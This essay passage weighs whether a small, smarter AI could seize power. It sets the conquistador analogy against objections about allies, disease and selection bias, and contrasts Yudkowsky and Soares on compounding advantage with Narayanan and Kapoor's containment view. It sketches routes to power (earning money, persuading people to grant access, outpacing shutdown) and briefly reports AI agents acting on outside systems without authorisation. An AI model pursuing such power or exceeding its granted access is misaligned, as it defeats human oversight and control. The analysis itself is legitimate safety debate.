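- Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

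Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had somewhat better technology and more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples, but nothing that made them invincible. They also knew little about the places they attacked and often fought one another. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. None of them could have predicted the course of these wars, and they made many of their plans as they went.

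The first objection is that the Spaniards didn't beat the Aztecs by themselves. Cortés made the final attack with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom hated Aztec rule. Kokotajlo accepts that, seen this way, one large coalition defeated another, and he builds his account on it. In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. A conqueror can start with a small force because he never has to face everyone at once.

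But a reader of the talk, citing the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, points out that native peoples were also seeking allies against one another. The city of Tlaxcala had its own reasons to fight the Aztecs and used the Spaniards to do it. Cunning can help explain how Cortés won allies, but it is harder to explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling Tlaxcala rather than the reverse. Kokotajlo attributes this partly to cunning but "mostly" to other things, which he doesn't identify. Spain could keep sending people and weapons, and repeated epidemics weakened every native power that might have challenged it.

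The second objection concerns disease. One critic argues that it was the main cause of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, because a society that loses 90% of its people can no longer organise its defence. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a new Aztec emperor before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answers that even a tenth of the population would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He briefly added a note limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books.

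The 90% figure doesn't fit either argument well. Losses on that scale built up over about a century of epidemics, so Cortés and probably Pizarro faced societies that had lost far fewer people. But losing commanders in the middle of a war can do more damage than one would expect from the number of deaths. Afonso's case avoids the problem of disease but supports a weaker conclusion, because he was trying to hold ports rather than conquer the empires behind them.

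A third objection is that Kokotajlo chose cases that had succeeded. He replies that three such conquests from one small region within about 30 years can't be coincidence. He also says he predicted a third case before he searched for one and found Afonso. This is some evidence of a pattern, but he was searching for another success. When asked about failures after the talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four reached safety. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513.

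The successes can't show how often such attempts work without a count of the failures. Kokotajlo claims only that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large region, and the cases support that. The conquerors seem to be the few who survived very large risks, rather than people who gained steadily from a small advantage. Cortés lost much of his army when he fled the Aztec capital in 1520, and a little more bad luck that night might have ended his expedition.

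### Whether intelligence brings power

Yudkowsky and Soares use the conquistadors in a similar way in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a further supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that small intellectual advantages can become large practical ones and can "compound extremely quickly", and they expect an AI's advantages to be large from the start. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to match one firing, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They are arguing about what physics allows, not reporting a measurement of any AI. The blitz results suggest that such speed would help most in contests that leave people little time to think.

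How quickly an advantage compounds depends on its size. An AI that starts with 1% of its rival's resources catches up in about four years if its resources grow 10% a month relative to the rival's, but needs almost 39 years if they grow 1% a month. During that time the rival can copy its methods, find allies or shut it down. The conquistadors are also weak evidence about intelligence, because nobody thinks they were much smarter than the people they conquered. Their advantages were equipment, experience and circumstances, and an intelligent agent would still have to acquire such advantages.

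Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep increasing, but they think people can stop a very capable system from gaining dangerous amounts of power. One of their methods, taken from computer security, is to give a system access only to what it needs for its task.

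Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability doesn't automatically bring power, since a brilliant strategist in prison has no army to command. But intelligence can help an agent gain power, just as people built their tools and knowledge by thinking as well as by experiment. A capable agent might earn money, design better equipment or persuade someone to give it access, and AI has already out-persuaded professionals in some settings. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't address the contests in which a strategic advantage would matter most.

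The argument from relative advantage assumes an agent that can act. Even Kasparov can't win a chess game if he can't make moves. In 2026, AI agents acted on outside systems without authorisation, so people can't rely on an AI having only the access they meant to give it.

A superintelligence's rivals would also have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working alone, and see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people. Chess gives this some support. Leela's tricks work because people make mistakes, and a person who started with an extra knight and copied Stockfish's moves would almost certainly beat Leela. titotal also suggests that people working with a weaker AI that they can control might defeat a stronger one that they can't. But in ordinary chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a person working with an AI can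 hardly do better than follow its advice. If other contests become like that, people will keep their advantage in resources only as long as the AI advising them is on their side.
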